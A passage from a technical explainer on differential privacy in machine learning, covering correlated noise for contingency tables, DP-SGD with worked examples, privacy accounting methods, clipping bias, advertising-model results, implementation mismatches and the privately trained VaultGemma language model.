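Adding a record changes each of these by exactly 1, up or down. For features 1 and 2 of the toy dataset, the total is 5, the single-feature differences are 1 and −1, and the pair difference is −1. Each row of the table is a quarter of the sum of these four numbers, with some signs reversed. For example, the row for 1 and B is (5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2, as in the original table.

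The holder adds noise to these numbers, then computes all the tables from them as post-processing. The noise variance for each number is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tables that use it. Features with more than two values need complex numbers (the Fourier transform), but the steps are the same. The scheme also covers label counts if the holder treats the label as one more feature that appears in every table.

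An analyst who receives tables with independent noise can recover part of the gain on their own by averaging the repeated measurements of each shared total. The next table compares the two approaches for record counts on all 171 pairs of 19 features. Each row gives the standard deviation as a share of that of the original independent noise, at the same level of privacy.

| Values per feature | Analyst averages shared totals | Holder uses weighted Fourier method |
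|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 39% |
| 10 | 91% | 85% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The saving almost disappears for features with many values, because most of the information in such a table is unique to that pair of features. The advertising data has up to 100,000 values per feature, so its largest tables would benefit little. The method also has to compute every row, including the empty ones, so it does not solve the problem of 10 billion combinations.

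These savings are compatible with the optimality result of Wei and colleagues because that result assumes one record could move the released numbers in any direction. In overlapping tables, a record can move them only in ways that keep the shared totals consistent, and we can use this constraint by correlating the noise across tables.

Lebeda and colleagues prove that no other method that adds unbiased Gaussian noise, correlated or not, has a lower average variance for a set of contingency tables. The earlier ResidualPlanner (2023) achieves the same accuracy with a different set of measurements. *Accurate and Scalable Matrix Mechanisms via Divide and Conquer* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third method, QuerySmasher, which matches both on plain tables and improves on them for other requests, such as counts of records below a threshold. Further gains on plain tables would require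 methods that accept some bias or adapt to the data.

An analyst can introduce such bias after the release without weakening the privacy guarantee. Balle and Wang recommend shrinking noisy values towards what the analyst already expects. If the true counts in a table are normally distributed around a known average with standard deviation w, the best estimate multiplies each noisy count's deviation from that average by w²/(w² + σ²). With σ = 17, this halves the mean squared error when w = 17 but reduces it by only 1% when w = 170, so shrinkage helps mainly in tables whose counts differ by no more than the noise.

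## How does DP-SGD train a model with noisy gradients?

DP-SGD applies the Gaussian mechanism once per training step, to a sum of gradients instead of a count. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), Song and colleagues added noise to SGD for linear classifiers in 2013, and a year later Bassily and colleagues used the random choice of batches to reduce the privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues published the standard version in 2016. They added clipping, which made the method usable for neural networks, and a tighter bound on the total privacy loss.

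### One step

A step starts from the current parameters θ and a dataset of n records.

1. Put each record in the batch independently with probability q, so that the expected batch size is B = qn.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its L2 length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum.
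5. Divide the noisy sum by B and update the parameters: θ_new = θ − η · (noisy sum)/B, where η is the step size.

Take the toy dataset of five ad displays, with all four parameters at zero, q = 0.6, C = 0.8, σ = 1 and η = 1. The expected batch size is 3. Suppose the random draw picks records 3, 4 and 5.

| | w0 | w1 | w2 | w3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 |
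| Record 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 |
| Record 4, clipped | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.80 |
| Record 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sum after clipping | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | |
| Noise (one random draw) | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −1.1 | |
| Noisy sum | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1.5 | |
| Noisy sum divided by 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | |

Clipping shrinks only record 4's gradient, which is the only one longer than 0.8. The new parameters are (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.5). Without noise they would have been (−0.2, 0.13, −0.03, 0.13), so the noise moved the first two in the wrong direction. This is normal for a batch of three, because the standard deviation of the noise in each entry equals the most that any one record can contribute. The noise in the sum doesn't grow with the batch, so with an expected batch size of 3,000, its standard deviation after dividing by the batch size would be only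 0.00027.

### Why each operation is needed

Clipping limits the sensitivity of the sum. Adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. Without clipping, a neural network's gradients may have no known maximum length, so no fixed amount of noise would guarantee differential privacy.

The trainer has to clip each record's gradient before adding the gradients up. If it clipped only the total, one record with an enormous gradient could still reverse the total's direction, and the noise would have to hide a change as large as the signal. To save memory, some software clips the average gradient of a small group of records. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that this keeps the privacy guarantee but adds more noise relative to the signal.

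The noise scales with the clipping norm C, so C cancels out of the privacy calculation. Only the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T affect ε at a given δ. The trainer divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether a particular record is in the data. Post-processing the noisy gradient doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, so the trainer can also feed it to other optimisers, such as Adam.

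### An observer who sees every model

The standard proof assumes the observer sees the noisy gradient of every step. The models are post-processing of these gradients, and *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) uses the same argument for the final model. A trainer can therefore publish every saved version, or an average of several, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

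A record in one batch also affects later steps, because it changes the model used to compute all later gradients. This indirect effect adds no privacy loss, since it passes through a noisy model that the observer already has. In *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) prove that Gaussian noise gives the same guarantee whether the models depend on earlier outputs or are fixed in advance. This requires the sensitivity limit to hold for every possible sequence of models, which clipping ensures. They warn that the result does not extend to all mechanisms.

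The observer must not see the gradients before noise is added or learn which records each batch contained. Publishing only the final model should reveal less than also publishing the intermediate ones, but this is hard to prove for neural networks. Most analyses that prove a stronger privacy guarantee when the intermediate models are hidden need restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss (one where every local minimum is also a global minimum).

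### Amplification by sampling

A record that is not in the batch has no effect on that step. If a step would be (ε, δ)-differentially private with the record's presence in the batch known, then secret sampling at rate q improves the guarantee to

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

Sampling helps most when each step is already quite private. At a sampling rate of q = 0.01, it reduces an ε of 1 to 0.017, almost a factor of 59, but reduces an ε of 5 only to 0.91, a factor of 5.5.

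The formula depends on how the trainer picks the batch. Poisson sampling draws each example independently, so batch sizes vary, and analysts usually pair it with add-or-remove neighbours. They usually pair random batches of fixed size with replacement neighbours, so the two values of ε are not directly comparable. Shuffling the data once and reading it in order is neither kind of sampling, and its best known guarantees are weaker.

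### Adding up the loss over 10,000 steps

Abadi and colleagues illustrated their accounting method, the moments accountant, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10^(−5). After 10,000 steps, each record has been used in about 100 of them. For this run, the advanced composition theorem, which they call strong composition, gives ε = 9.34, while the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26.

To check the strong composition figure, we can set aside half of δ for the theorem and divide the rest among the steps. The classical Gaussian formula then gives each step an ε of 1.46 before sampling. Dividing this by 100 to account for sampling gives a total of 9.35, but that shortcut is accurate only for small ε. The exact sampling formula gives 0.0325 per step instead of 0.0146, which raises the total to about 27. The 2016 comparison therefore understated the older method's ε.

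Composition theorems lose so much because they reduce each step to a single (ε, δ) pair before adding. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, argues that such pairs suit Gaussian noise poorly. He proposed measuring the loss by the Rényi divergence, which for two output distributions P and Q and an order α above 1 is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α], with x drawn from Q.

This is an average of the probability ratio raised to a power, on a logarithmic scale. Larger values of α give more weight to the most revealing outputs. A mechanism has Rényi differential privacy with cost r at order α if the divergence is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets. At any fixed order, the costs of successive steps simply add up. A total cost r then implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

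ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The moments accountant is the same calculation in earlier notation. For Poisson sampling and whole-number orders, the cost of one DP-SGD step under add-or-remove neighbours is

1/(α − 1) · ln Σ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to α. The accountant computes this for many orders and keeps the one with the lowest final ε. In the 2016 example the best order is close to 20.

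| Order α | Cost of 10,000 steps | Added by conversion | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| 40 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 1.62 |

In 2020, Balle and colleagues published an improved conversion formula that lowers ε for this run from 1.26 to 1.04 without any change to the training. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers basic results on the composition theorem and the Gaussian mechanism in a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof.

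### zCDP, for noise without sampling

Without sampling, the Rényi cost of the Gaussian mechanism is α · Δ2²/(2σ²), where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise itself. The cost is a straight line in α, so its slope describes the whole curve. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke defined in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), uses that slope as its measure. A mechanism is ρ-zCDP if its Rényi cost is at most ρα at every order α above 1. The Gaussian mechanism has ρ = Δ2²/(2σ²), the values of ρ add up across releases, and the total implies

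ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

For the tables of the 2021 advertising competition, Δ2² = 570 and σ = 17, so ρ = 0.99. At δ = 10^(−10), the formula gives ε = 10.5, while the exact condition gives about 9.5. The formula is slightly looser, but it lets a data holder track the privacy budget by addition, which is convenient when releasing many tables.

zCDP is a poor fit for DP-SGD with sampled batches, because sampling bends the line. *AdaPrivate-TS* (2026), which applies sampled Gaussian noise to a different learning problem, states its guarantee in Rényi terms for this reason.

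### Numerical accountants

Rényi accounting still loses some tightness in the final conversion to ε and δ. Numerical accountants avoid this by computing the full distribution of the privacy loss for one step on a fine grid of values. They combine this distribution over T steps, usually with a fast Fourier transform, and calculate ε and δ from the result. Software libraries call these methods PLD (privacy loss distribution) or PRV (privacy loss random variable) accountants.

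A PLD accountant improves on Rényi accounting most for short runs. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10^(−6). After one pass through the data, Rényi accounting gives ε = 1.2 and a PLD accountant gives ε = 0.59. After 100 passes, they give 4.95 and 4.62.

Numerical accounting also gives a tighter privacy bound for the 2016 example. Dong and Özgür (2026), in *Less Random, More Private*, calculate that ε = 1.26 requires a σ of 3.12, 22% less noise than the original 4. With σ left at 4, ε would be about 0.95.

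That last figure comes from a central limit approximation. Over many steps at a low sampling rate, DP-SGD behaves like a single Gaussian release with

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where μ is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. The 2016 run has μ = 0.254. The formula also shows what sampling achieves. Suppose the trainer used all the records in every step, which makes the signal 100 times as large, and raised σ to 400 to keep the same ratio of signal to noise. Then μ would be √10,000/400 = 0.25, almost the same. Sampling therefore gives nearly the privacy of full-data training with 1% of the gradient computations. At low noise this breaks down, because e^(1/σ²) grows very quickly as σ falls below 1.

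### New results on sampling and accounting

Poisson sampling is the usual choice partly because it is easy to analyse, but some records take part far more often than others. In a run of 176 steps where each record takes part three times on average, about 1% of records take part eight times or more, and the guarantee has to cover them. Dong and Özgür study balanced iteration subsampling, in which each record joins exactly k steps, chosen at random. They prove that, among schemes that choose each record's steps independently of other records, it is the best in the limits of very low and very high noise.

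The benefit in practice depends on the noise level. For that run of 176 steps, with ε = 8, balanced sampling needs a σ of 0.506 instead of 0.560. This 9.6% reduction is the largest among more than 60 settings that Dong and Özgür took from earlier research. In the 2016 example, both schemes need a σ of 3.12. Dong and Özgür did not train models for the comparison. They rely on earlier evidence that the two schemes give equally accurate models at the same noise level.

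Privacy accounting is harder for balanced sampling because a record's appearances in different steps are no longer independent. An earlier Rényi analysis required a σ of 4.42 in the 2016 example, which made balanced sampling look much worse than Poisson sampling. Dong and Özgür simulate many outputs and estimate δ from them, adding a margin in case the estimate is wrong. Each setting took between 12 minutes and 12 hours on ordinary processors. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) uses Fourier transforms to do the accounting for the same kind of sampling.

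Numerical accountants do not always give the lowest ε. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, examines fixed-size batches where neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. A numerical accountant needs one pair of worst-case distributions that covers every value of ε, while a Rényi accountant needs a pair that is worst only at a single order, which can be less pessimistic. Bok uses this difference to derive a new Rényi bound, which in many settings gives a lower ε than numerical methods once the number of steps is large. For short runs, numerical methods often give the lower ε. Both methods give valid upper bounds on ε, so a trainer can compute both and report the smaller one.

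### When random sampling is impossible

Privacy amplification requires the trainer to be able to draw any record at any step. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) note that this is often not possible. Random access to a very large dataset can be impractical, and in federated learning the server can use only the devices that are available.

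Losing amplification makes the privacy guarantee much weaker. If the 2016 run had used fixed batches in a fixed order, with each record taking part once in each of 100 passes, μ would have been √100/4 = 2.5, and ε would have been 13.2 instead of about 0.95.

Correlating the noise across steps is another way to save privacy budget. With a constant step size η, the model after t steps is the starting model minus η times the sum of the first t noisy gradients. The trainer therefore needs accurate running sums, and can accept more noise in each gradient if much of it later cancels out. DP-SGD adds independent noise at each step, so after 1,024 steps the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is 32 times that of the noise in one gradient.

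DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), a method from Kairouz and colleagues, uses a binary tree. The leaves are the gradients of the individual steps, and each node above them holds the sum of the leaves below it. The trainer adds noise to every node and builds each running sum from as few nodes as possible. With 1,024 steps, each gradient appears in 11 nodes, so the noise variance per node must be 11 times as large. Any running sum needs at most 10 nodes, so if each record takes part only once, the standard deviation of the sum's noise is at most √(10 × 11), or about 10.5, times the single-step noise of DP-SGD with the same guarantee.

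A simpler scheme in the tutorial by Pillutla and colleagues does better still for a run of this length. In each step, the trainer adds fresh noise and subtracts a fraction λ of the previous step's fresh noise. With λ = 1 − 1/√1,024, or about 0.97, the fresh noise must be 4 times as large as in DP-SGD, because reusing it gives an observer more chances to filter it out. Each noisy gradient is 5.6 times as noisy as before, but almost all of this noise cancels in the next step, so the noise in the running sum is at most 5.7 instead of 32. In general, the variance of the noise in the running sum grows with the square root of the number of steps rather than in proportion to it, and the best schemes known reduce the growth to a power of the logarithm.

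Matrix-factorisation mechanisms include all these schemes. Let G be a matrix with one clipped gradient per row, and A a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that AG contains the running sums. The designer splits A into a product BC, and the trainer releases

AG + BZ,

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. When each record takes part once, the required noise is proportional to the length of the longest column of C. DP-SGD is the case where C is the identity matrix and B equals A. Choosing other factors trades a larger C, which requires more noise, against a smaller B, which passes on less of it.

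The guarantee holds for any order of the data, but only if there is a limit on how often each record takes part. When a record returns in later passes, its contributions can fall in several columns of C or in the same tree node more than once. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked this in the first published version of their analysis and had to correct it.

In experiments on four benchmark datasets, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD without amplification at every privacy level. It also beat DP-SGD with amplification at moderate to large ε, although for long runs the correction raised the ε at which DP-FTRL overtook it. Ponomareva and colleagues cite later matrix-factorisation methods that also outperform DP-SGD at some small values of ε.

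### Memory, and combining both methods

Correlated noise requires the trainer to keep earlier noise vectors, each as large as the model. A model with a billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes per vector at standard precision, so storing 2,000 of them would take 8 terabytes. Early methods for several passes through the data needed one vector per step, according to *DP-λCGD* (2026), while a more recent one improved on DP-SGD with only four vectors. DP-λCGD correlates each step's noise only with the previous step's and uses about as much memory as DP-SGD. In the paper's experiments, it was more accurate than DP-SGD and competitive with methods that use much longer histories.

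*Beyond Square Roots* (Kalinin and Andersson, 2026) addresses the range between these extremes. The leading method for long histories is close to optimal when it can store many vectors but performs poorly when it can store only a few. The paper's new factorisation lowers the error and improves private training when memory is limited.

Designers usually choose a factorisation by the error in the running sums, but DP-λCGD reports that this error doesn't perfectly predict the trained model's accuracy. Pillutla and colleagues list finding a better criterion among the field's open problems.

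A trainer can combine correlated noise with random sampling where such sampling is possible. The usual privacy accounting methods don't apply directly, because the same noise appears in several steps and the privacy loss can't be computed for each step separately and then added up. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* handles schemes where only nearby steps share noise, by sampling records so that each one's appearances are far enough apart. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) covers a wider range of matrix factorisations and computes its guarantees without simulation.

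## Where does DP-SGD fail even with full access to the records?

Better accounting and correlated noise reduce the noise that DP-SGD needs, but it still lowers accuracy and takes more memory and time, even when the trainer holds every record. Some trainers also report a stronger privacy guarantee than their code provides.

### Noise grows with the number of parameters

DP-SGD adds noise of the same size to every entry of the gradient sum, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a million parameters, a clipping norm C of 1 and a noise multiplier σ of 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000. The clipped gradients from a batch of 1,024 records have a sum of length at most 1,024, and only if they all point the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the sum would have a length of about 32.

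Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that no private method can avoid this dependence in general. They study convex losses, scaled so that each record's loss changes at a rate of at most 1 and the allowed parameters lie in a region of diameter 1. For n records and p parameters, there are datasets on which any (ε, δ)-differentially private method exceeds the lowest possible total loss by at least the order of

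min(n, √p/ε).

Ignoring constant factors, the excess per record is therefore √p/(nε). With a million parameters, a million records and ε = 1, it is 0.001. With only 1,000 records it is 1, which is no better than choosing the parameters without looking at the data. A model with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many records to keep the same bound.

The proof of this bound uses datasets in which each record is a list of p yes-or-no answers. The loss is linear, so the best parameters point in the direction of the average answers. Anyone who sees good parameters can therefore recover p approximate averages, and earlier work had shown how inaccurate a private release of p averages must be. Bassily and colleagues also prove that noisy SGD matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so another algorithm could improve on its worst case only by those factors.

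Real gradients are often spread across fewer directions than in these datasets. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) finds that a few directions account for most of the gradient when language models are privately fine-tuned (trained further on new data). It also proves that, for convex losses, the error need not grow with p if the gradients are concentrated enough. Noise in the other directions does little harm when moving along them barely changes the loss.

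The same contrast appears inside a single layer. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm measures the most it can stretch an input. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the noise has a length of 1,000 but a spectral norm of about 63, because it spreads over all directions. One record's gradient has a spectral norm equal to its length, so the sum of 1,024 aligned gradients could have a spectral norm about 16 times that of the noise.

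In DP-SGD, the gradient signal gets weaker relative to the added noise as layers get wider. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that a step size tuned on a small model therefore stops working on a wider one. Changing the step size can't restore the ratio, since it scales signal and noise alike. The paper's solution is to tune the small model with the same noise-to-signal ratio in each layer as the large model will have.

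A trainer can also add noise in fewer directions. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) projects the gradients onto a small set of directions that matter for the task, adds noise only in those directions, then converts the result back into a full update. With 100 directions instead of a million, the noise in the example above would have a length of 10. The method loses the part of the gradient outside the chosen directions, so it suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch.

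### Clipping shifts the answer

Clipping can bias the trained model even without noise. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for everyone. Four records have the label 0, one has the label 10, and the loss is half the squared error, so each record's gradient is θ minus its label. Ordinary training settles at the average, 2, where four gradients of 2 cancel one of −8. Clipping with C = 1 turns these into four gradients of 1 and one of −1. Their sum is 3, so training lowers θ until it reaches 0.25, where four gradients of 0.25 cancel one of −1. More records in the same proportions would give the same wrong answer. Raising C to 8 would remove the bias but require eight times as much noise.

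*Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (Denison, Ghazi and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off on about 40 million public records from the advertising company Criteo. It reports the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| ε | Batch size | Passes through the data | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
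| 0.5 | 1,024 | 8 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 8 | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.747 |
| 0.5 | 16,384 | 64 | | | 0.774 |

At ε = 0.5 and the usual batch size, a clipping threshold C of 30 adds so much noise that the model learns nothing. With batches 16 times as large and more passes over the data, the same C gives the best result in the table. At the same privacy level, a larger batch needs more noise in the sum, but less noise remains after dividing by the batch size, so the trainer can clip less.

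Gradient lengths change during training, so researchers have tried adjusting C along the way. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) lists several such methods. One steadily lowers C to half its starting value, another tracks a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, and a third uses the 90th percentile from public data.

These methods can still converge to the wrong answer. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) proves that SGD with quantile clipping has a bias similar to that of SGD with a constant C. In the five-record example, setting C to the median gradient length is even worse than setting C = 1. The median length is always θ, so clipping leaves four gradients of θ and one of −θ, and training moves the parameter to 0.

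Measuring gradient lengths usually takes some of the privacy budget too. *SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the room that short gradients leave below the clipping limit C. It appends a few extra numbers to each gradient, larger for shorter gradients, and keeps the length of the whole list within C. The sensitivity stays the same, so the usual noise also protects the extra numbers. From their noisy totals, the trainer estimates roughly how many gradients fall well below C and adjusts C accordingly. In tests at equal privacy budgets, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting. It still clips gradients, so it doesn't remove the bias.

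### Rare groups and rare facts

In the example, clipping raises the squared error on the only record with label 10 from 64 to 95, and lowers it on each of the other four from 4 to 0.06. In ordinary training, a small group that the model predicts badly has long gradients, which partly make up for its small numbers. Clipping limits the length of those gradients, so they no longer make up for the group's size.

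Noise also makes a pattern that only a small group shows much harder to learn than one that everyone shares. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 1,024 contains about ten of its records, which together can add at most about 10C to the sum. The other 1,014 records can add up to 1,014C, but the noise is the same for both.

A model trained with DP-SGD can't learn a fact that occurs in only one record without violating the privacy guarantee. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) makes this point about a language model that Google trained with ε = 2 for each sequence of text. If a model that never saw a sequence has a 1% chance of giving an answer, a model that did see it has at most a 7.4% chance. The limit rises to 55% for a fact in two sequences, although in practice a model needs many more examples to learn a fact reliably.

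### Sparse features and separate gradients

Advertising models represent each value of a feature, such as each publisher, by a short list of numbers called an embedding. In the click model of Denison and colleagues, a feature with a million values would have 63 numbers per value, or 63 million parameters. A batch of 1,024 records contains at most 1,024 of those values, so ordinary training updates at most 1,024 embeddings. DP-SGD has to add noise to all million, because skipping the others would reveal which values occurred in the batch.

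In this table, the row for a rare value receives mostly noise. The final click model trained for 150 passes with batches of 65,536, or about 73,000 steps. Over the whole run, with C = 1, σ = 1 and a constant step size, the noise in one row would add up to a length of about 2,100. Ten records with that row's value could contribute at most 1,500, and only if their gradients always pointed the same way and involved no other parameters. Denison and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they suggest future methods could exploit sparse gradients to reduce the noise.

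Clipping also requires the length of each record's gradient, but ordinary training software computes only the batch average. The simplest solution is to store every gradient separately. The click model has 78 million parameters, so each record's gradient takes 312 megabytes at standard precision, and a batch of 1,024 takes about 320 gigabytes.

Ghost clipping avoids storing each record's gradient. In a fully connected layer, one record's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the error signals at its outputs, so the gradient's length is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The trainer computes these lengths in a first pass. In a second pass, it weights each record's loss so that ordinary software returns the sum of the clipped gradients. The table gives training steps per second on one graphics processor.

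| Batch size | Ordinary training | Stored gradients | Ghost clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 62.7 | 7.5 | 28.6 |
| 1,024 | 14.2 | out of memory | 14.1 |
| 524,288 | 0.96 | out of memory | 0.80 |

Ghost clipping also works for embedding layers, and most advertising models consist of these two kinds of layer. Each training step for these models uses about as many resources as a step of ordinary training. The extra passes through the data add more computation, since the private click model made 150 passes and the ordinary one made five.

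### Results on advertising data

Before these 2022 experiments, many practitioners considered DP-SGD unworkable for ad models except at very large ε. Denison and colleagues tested it on three tasks: predicting clicks on the Criteo data, predicting purchases or other "conversions" on Google's own data, and predicting the number of conversions, also on Google's data. The table gives the increase in loss over a model trained without privacy. For the first two tasks, the loss is 1 minus the AUC.

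| ε | Clicks | Conversions | Number of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 10.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 9.5% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 68.2% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 7.3% | 60.6% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 5.8% | 41.2% |

For clicks at ε = 0.5, the AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.774. The gap narrows slowly and is still 5.6% at ε = 50, where there is little noise. Clipping and the changed training settings probably explain much of the remaining gap. The percentages for the number of conversions are hard to interpret because that loss leaves out a term that doesn't depend on the model, which makes its zero point arbitrary.

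The privacy guarantee covers single records, not users, and doesn't cover the search for good training settings. Each trial run uses the same private data and adds to the privacy loss, but Denison and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, don't count this added loss.

### When the code does not match the accounting

Most privacy accountants for DP-SGD assume Poisson sampling, but most training software shuffles the data and reads it in order, which is faster and gives batches of equal size. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

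Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much the guarantees can differ for one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 10^(−6).

| σ | Poisson sampling | Shuffling | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ε below 1.96 | ε above 10.994 | ε about 10.997 |
| 1.3 | ε below 0.031 | ε above 0.26 | |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling gives almost no more privacy than reading the records in a fixed order. One reason is that a shuffled record always takes part exactly once, while under Poisson sampling it has a 37% chance of never taking part. Fixed batch sizes also leak information, because the totals of the other batches can help an observer work out which batch held the record.

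The shuffling figures are lower limits on ε that better accounting cannot reduce, because Chua and colleagues calculated them from one pair of neighbouring datasets and one test that tells them apart. When ε is large enough, however, shuffling gives a smaller δ than Poisson sampling.

A privacy audit tests for such gaps experimentally. The auditor trains many models with and without a chosen record and counts how often an attack detects that record. If the attack has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. An audit can disprove a claimed guarantee but can't confirm one, because a stronger attack may exist. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) audits shuffled DP-SGD this way. It forms a neighbouring dataset by replacing a record with an empty one, which makes the guarantees of shuffling and Poisson sampling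 comparable.

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) reports that it is still common to train on shuffled batches but state privacy guarantees for Poisson sampling. The paper also proves a minimum noise level for one shuffled pass of M steps. If σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), the best observer can always determine whether a record was present substantially better than by guessing. For 10,000 steps the threshold is 0.23, and below it the observer can keep both error rates at 27% or less. In the paper's experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced model accuracy substantially. The same limit holds for Poisson sampling up to a constant factor, so switching to Poisson sampling does not remove it.

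A trainer can fix the mismatch with truncated Poisson sampling, which pads small batches and trims large ones to a fixed size. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) proposes this method, and Google used it for VaultGemma, where padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

### Language models trained from scratch

VaultGemma is a language model with a billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes training it for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and an expected batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The noise at each step has a length of about 19,400 times C, while the signal can reach about 518,000 times C. Batches this large make it workable to train a billion parameters.

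Google chose these settings with the help of *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). For that paper, McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They found that loss depends mainly on model size, number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. They could therefore run every experiment with batches of 1,024 and calculate afterwards which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would produce the same ratio.

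The best model for a given amount of computation is much smaller when training is private. For 10^22 arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. At ε between 1 and 10, a good run processes 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation without privacy is 20. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter.

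More computing power also stops helping eventually. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss barely improves beyond 10^20 operations, because only more data or a larger ε would reduce the noise further. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10^23 operations.

On standard tests, VaultGemma performs roughly like a model from 2019. The table gives scores in percent for answering school science questions (ARC-E), choosing the ending of a passage (HellaSwag) and recalling facts (TriviaQA).

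| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, without privacy | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The largest relative gap to Gemma 3 is in recalling facts, as we would expect if private training loses rare information. But Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole difference.

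The VaultGemma Team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its data. This is good evidence that the model did not memorise ordinary text, but a test on typical samples can miss leaks that a targeted attack would find.

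VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10^(−10) applies to one sequence. Long documents span several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Under the group privacy rule, a one-sequence document repeated seven times has a guarantee of only ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10^(−5).

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha cited it as proof that the method works at production scale, but the talk was about fine-tuning.

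### Is public data really public?

Fine-tuning avoids much of the accuracy loss. Developers first train a model without privacy on public data, usually text or images from the web, and apply DP-SGD only when adapting it to the private records. The model already has general knowledge, so it has less to learn from those records. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* describes results that approach those of non-private fine-tuning, and Narra and Zhang (2022), in *Private Ads prediction with DP-SGD*, suggest pretraining to narrow the gap for ad models.

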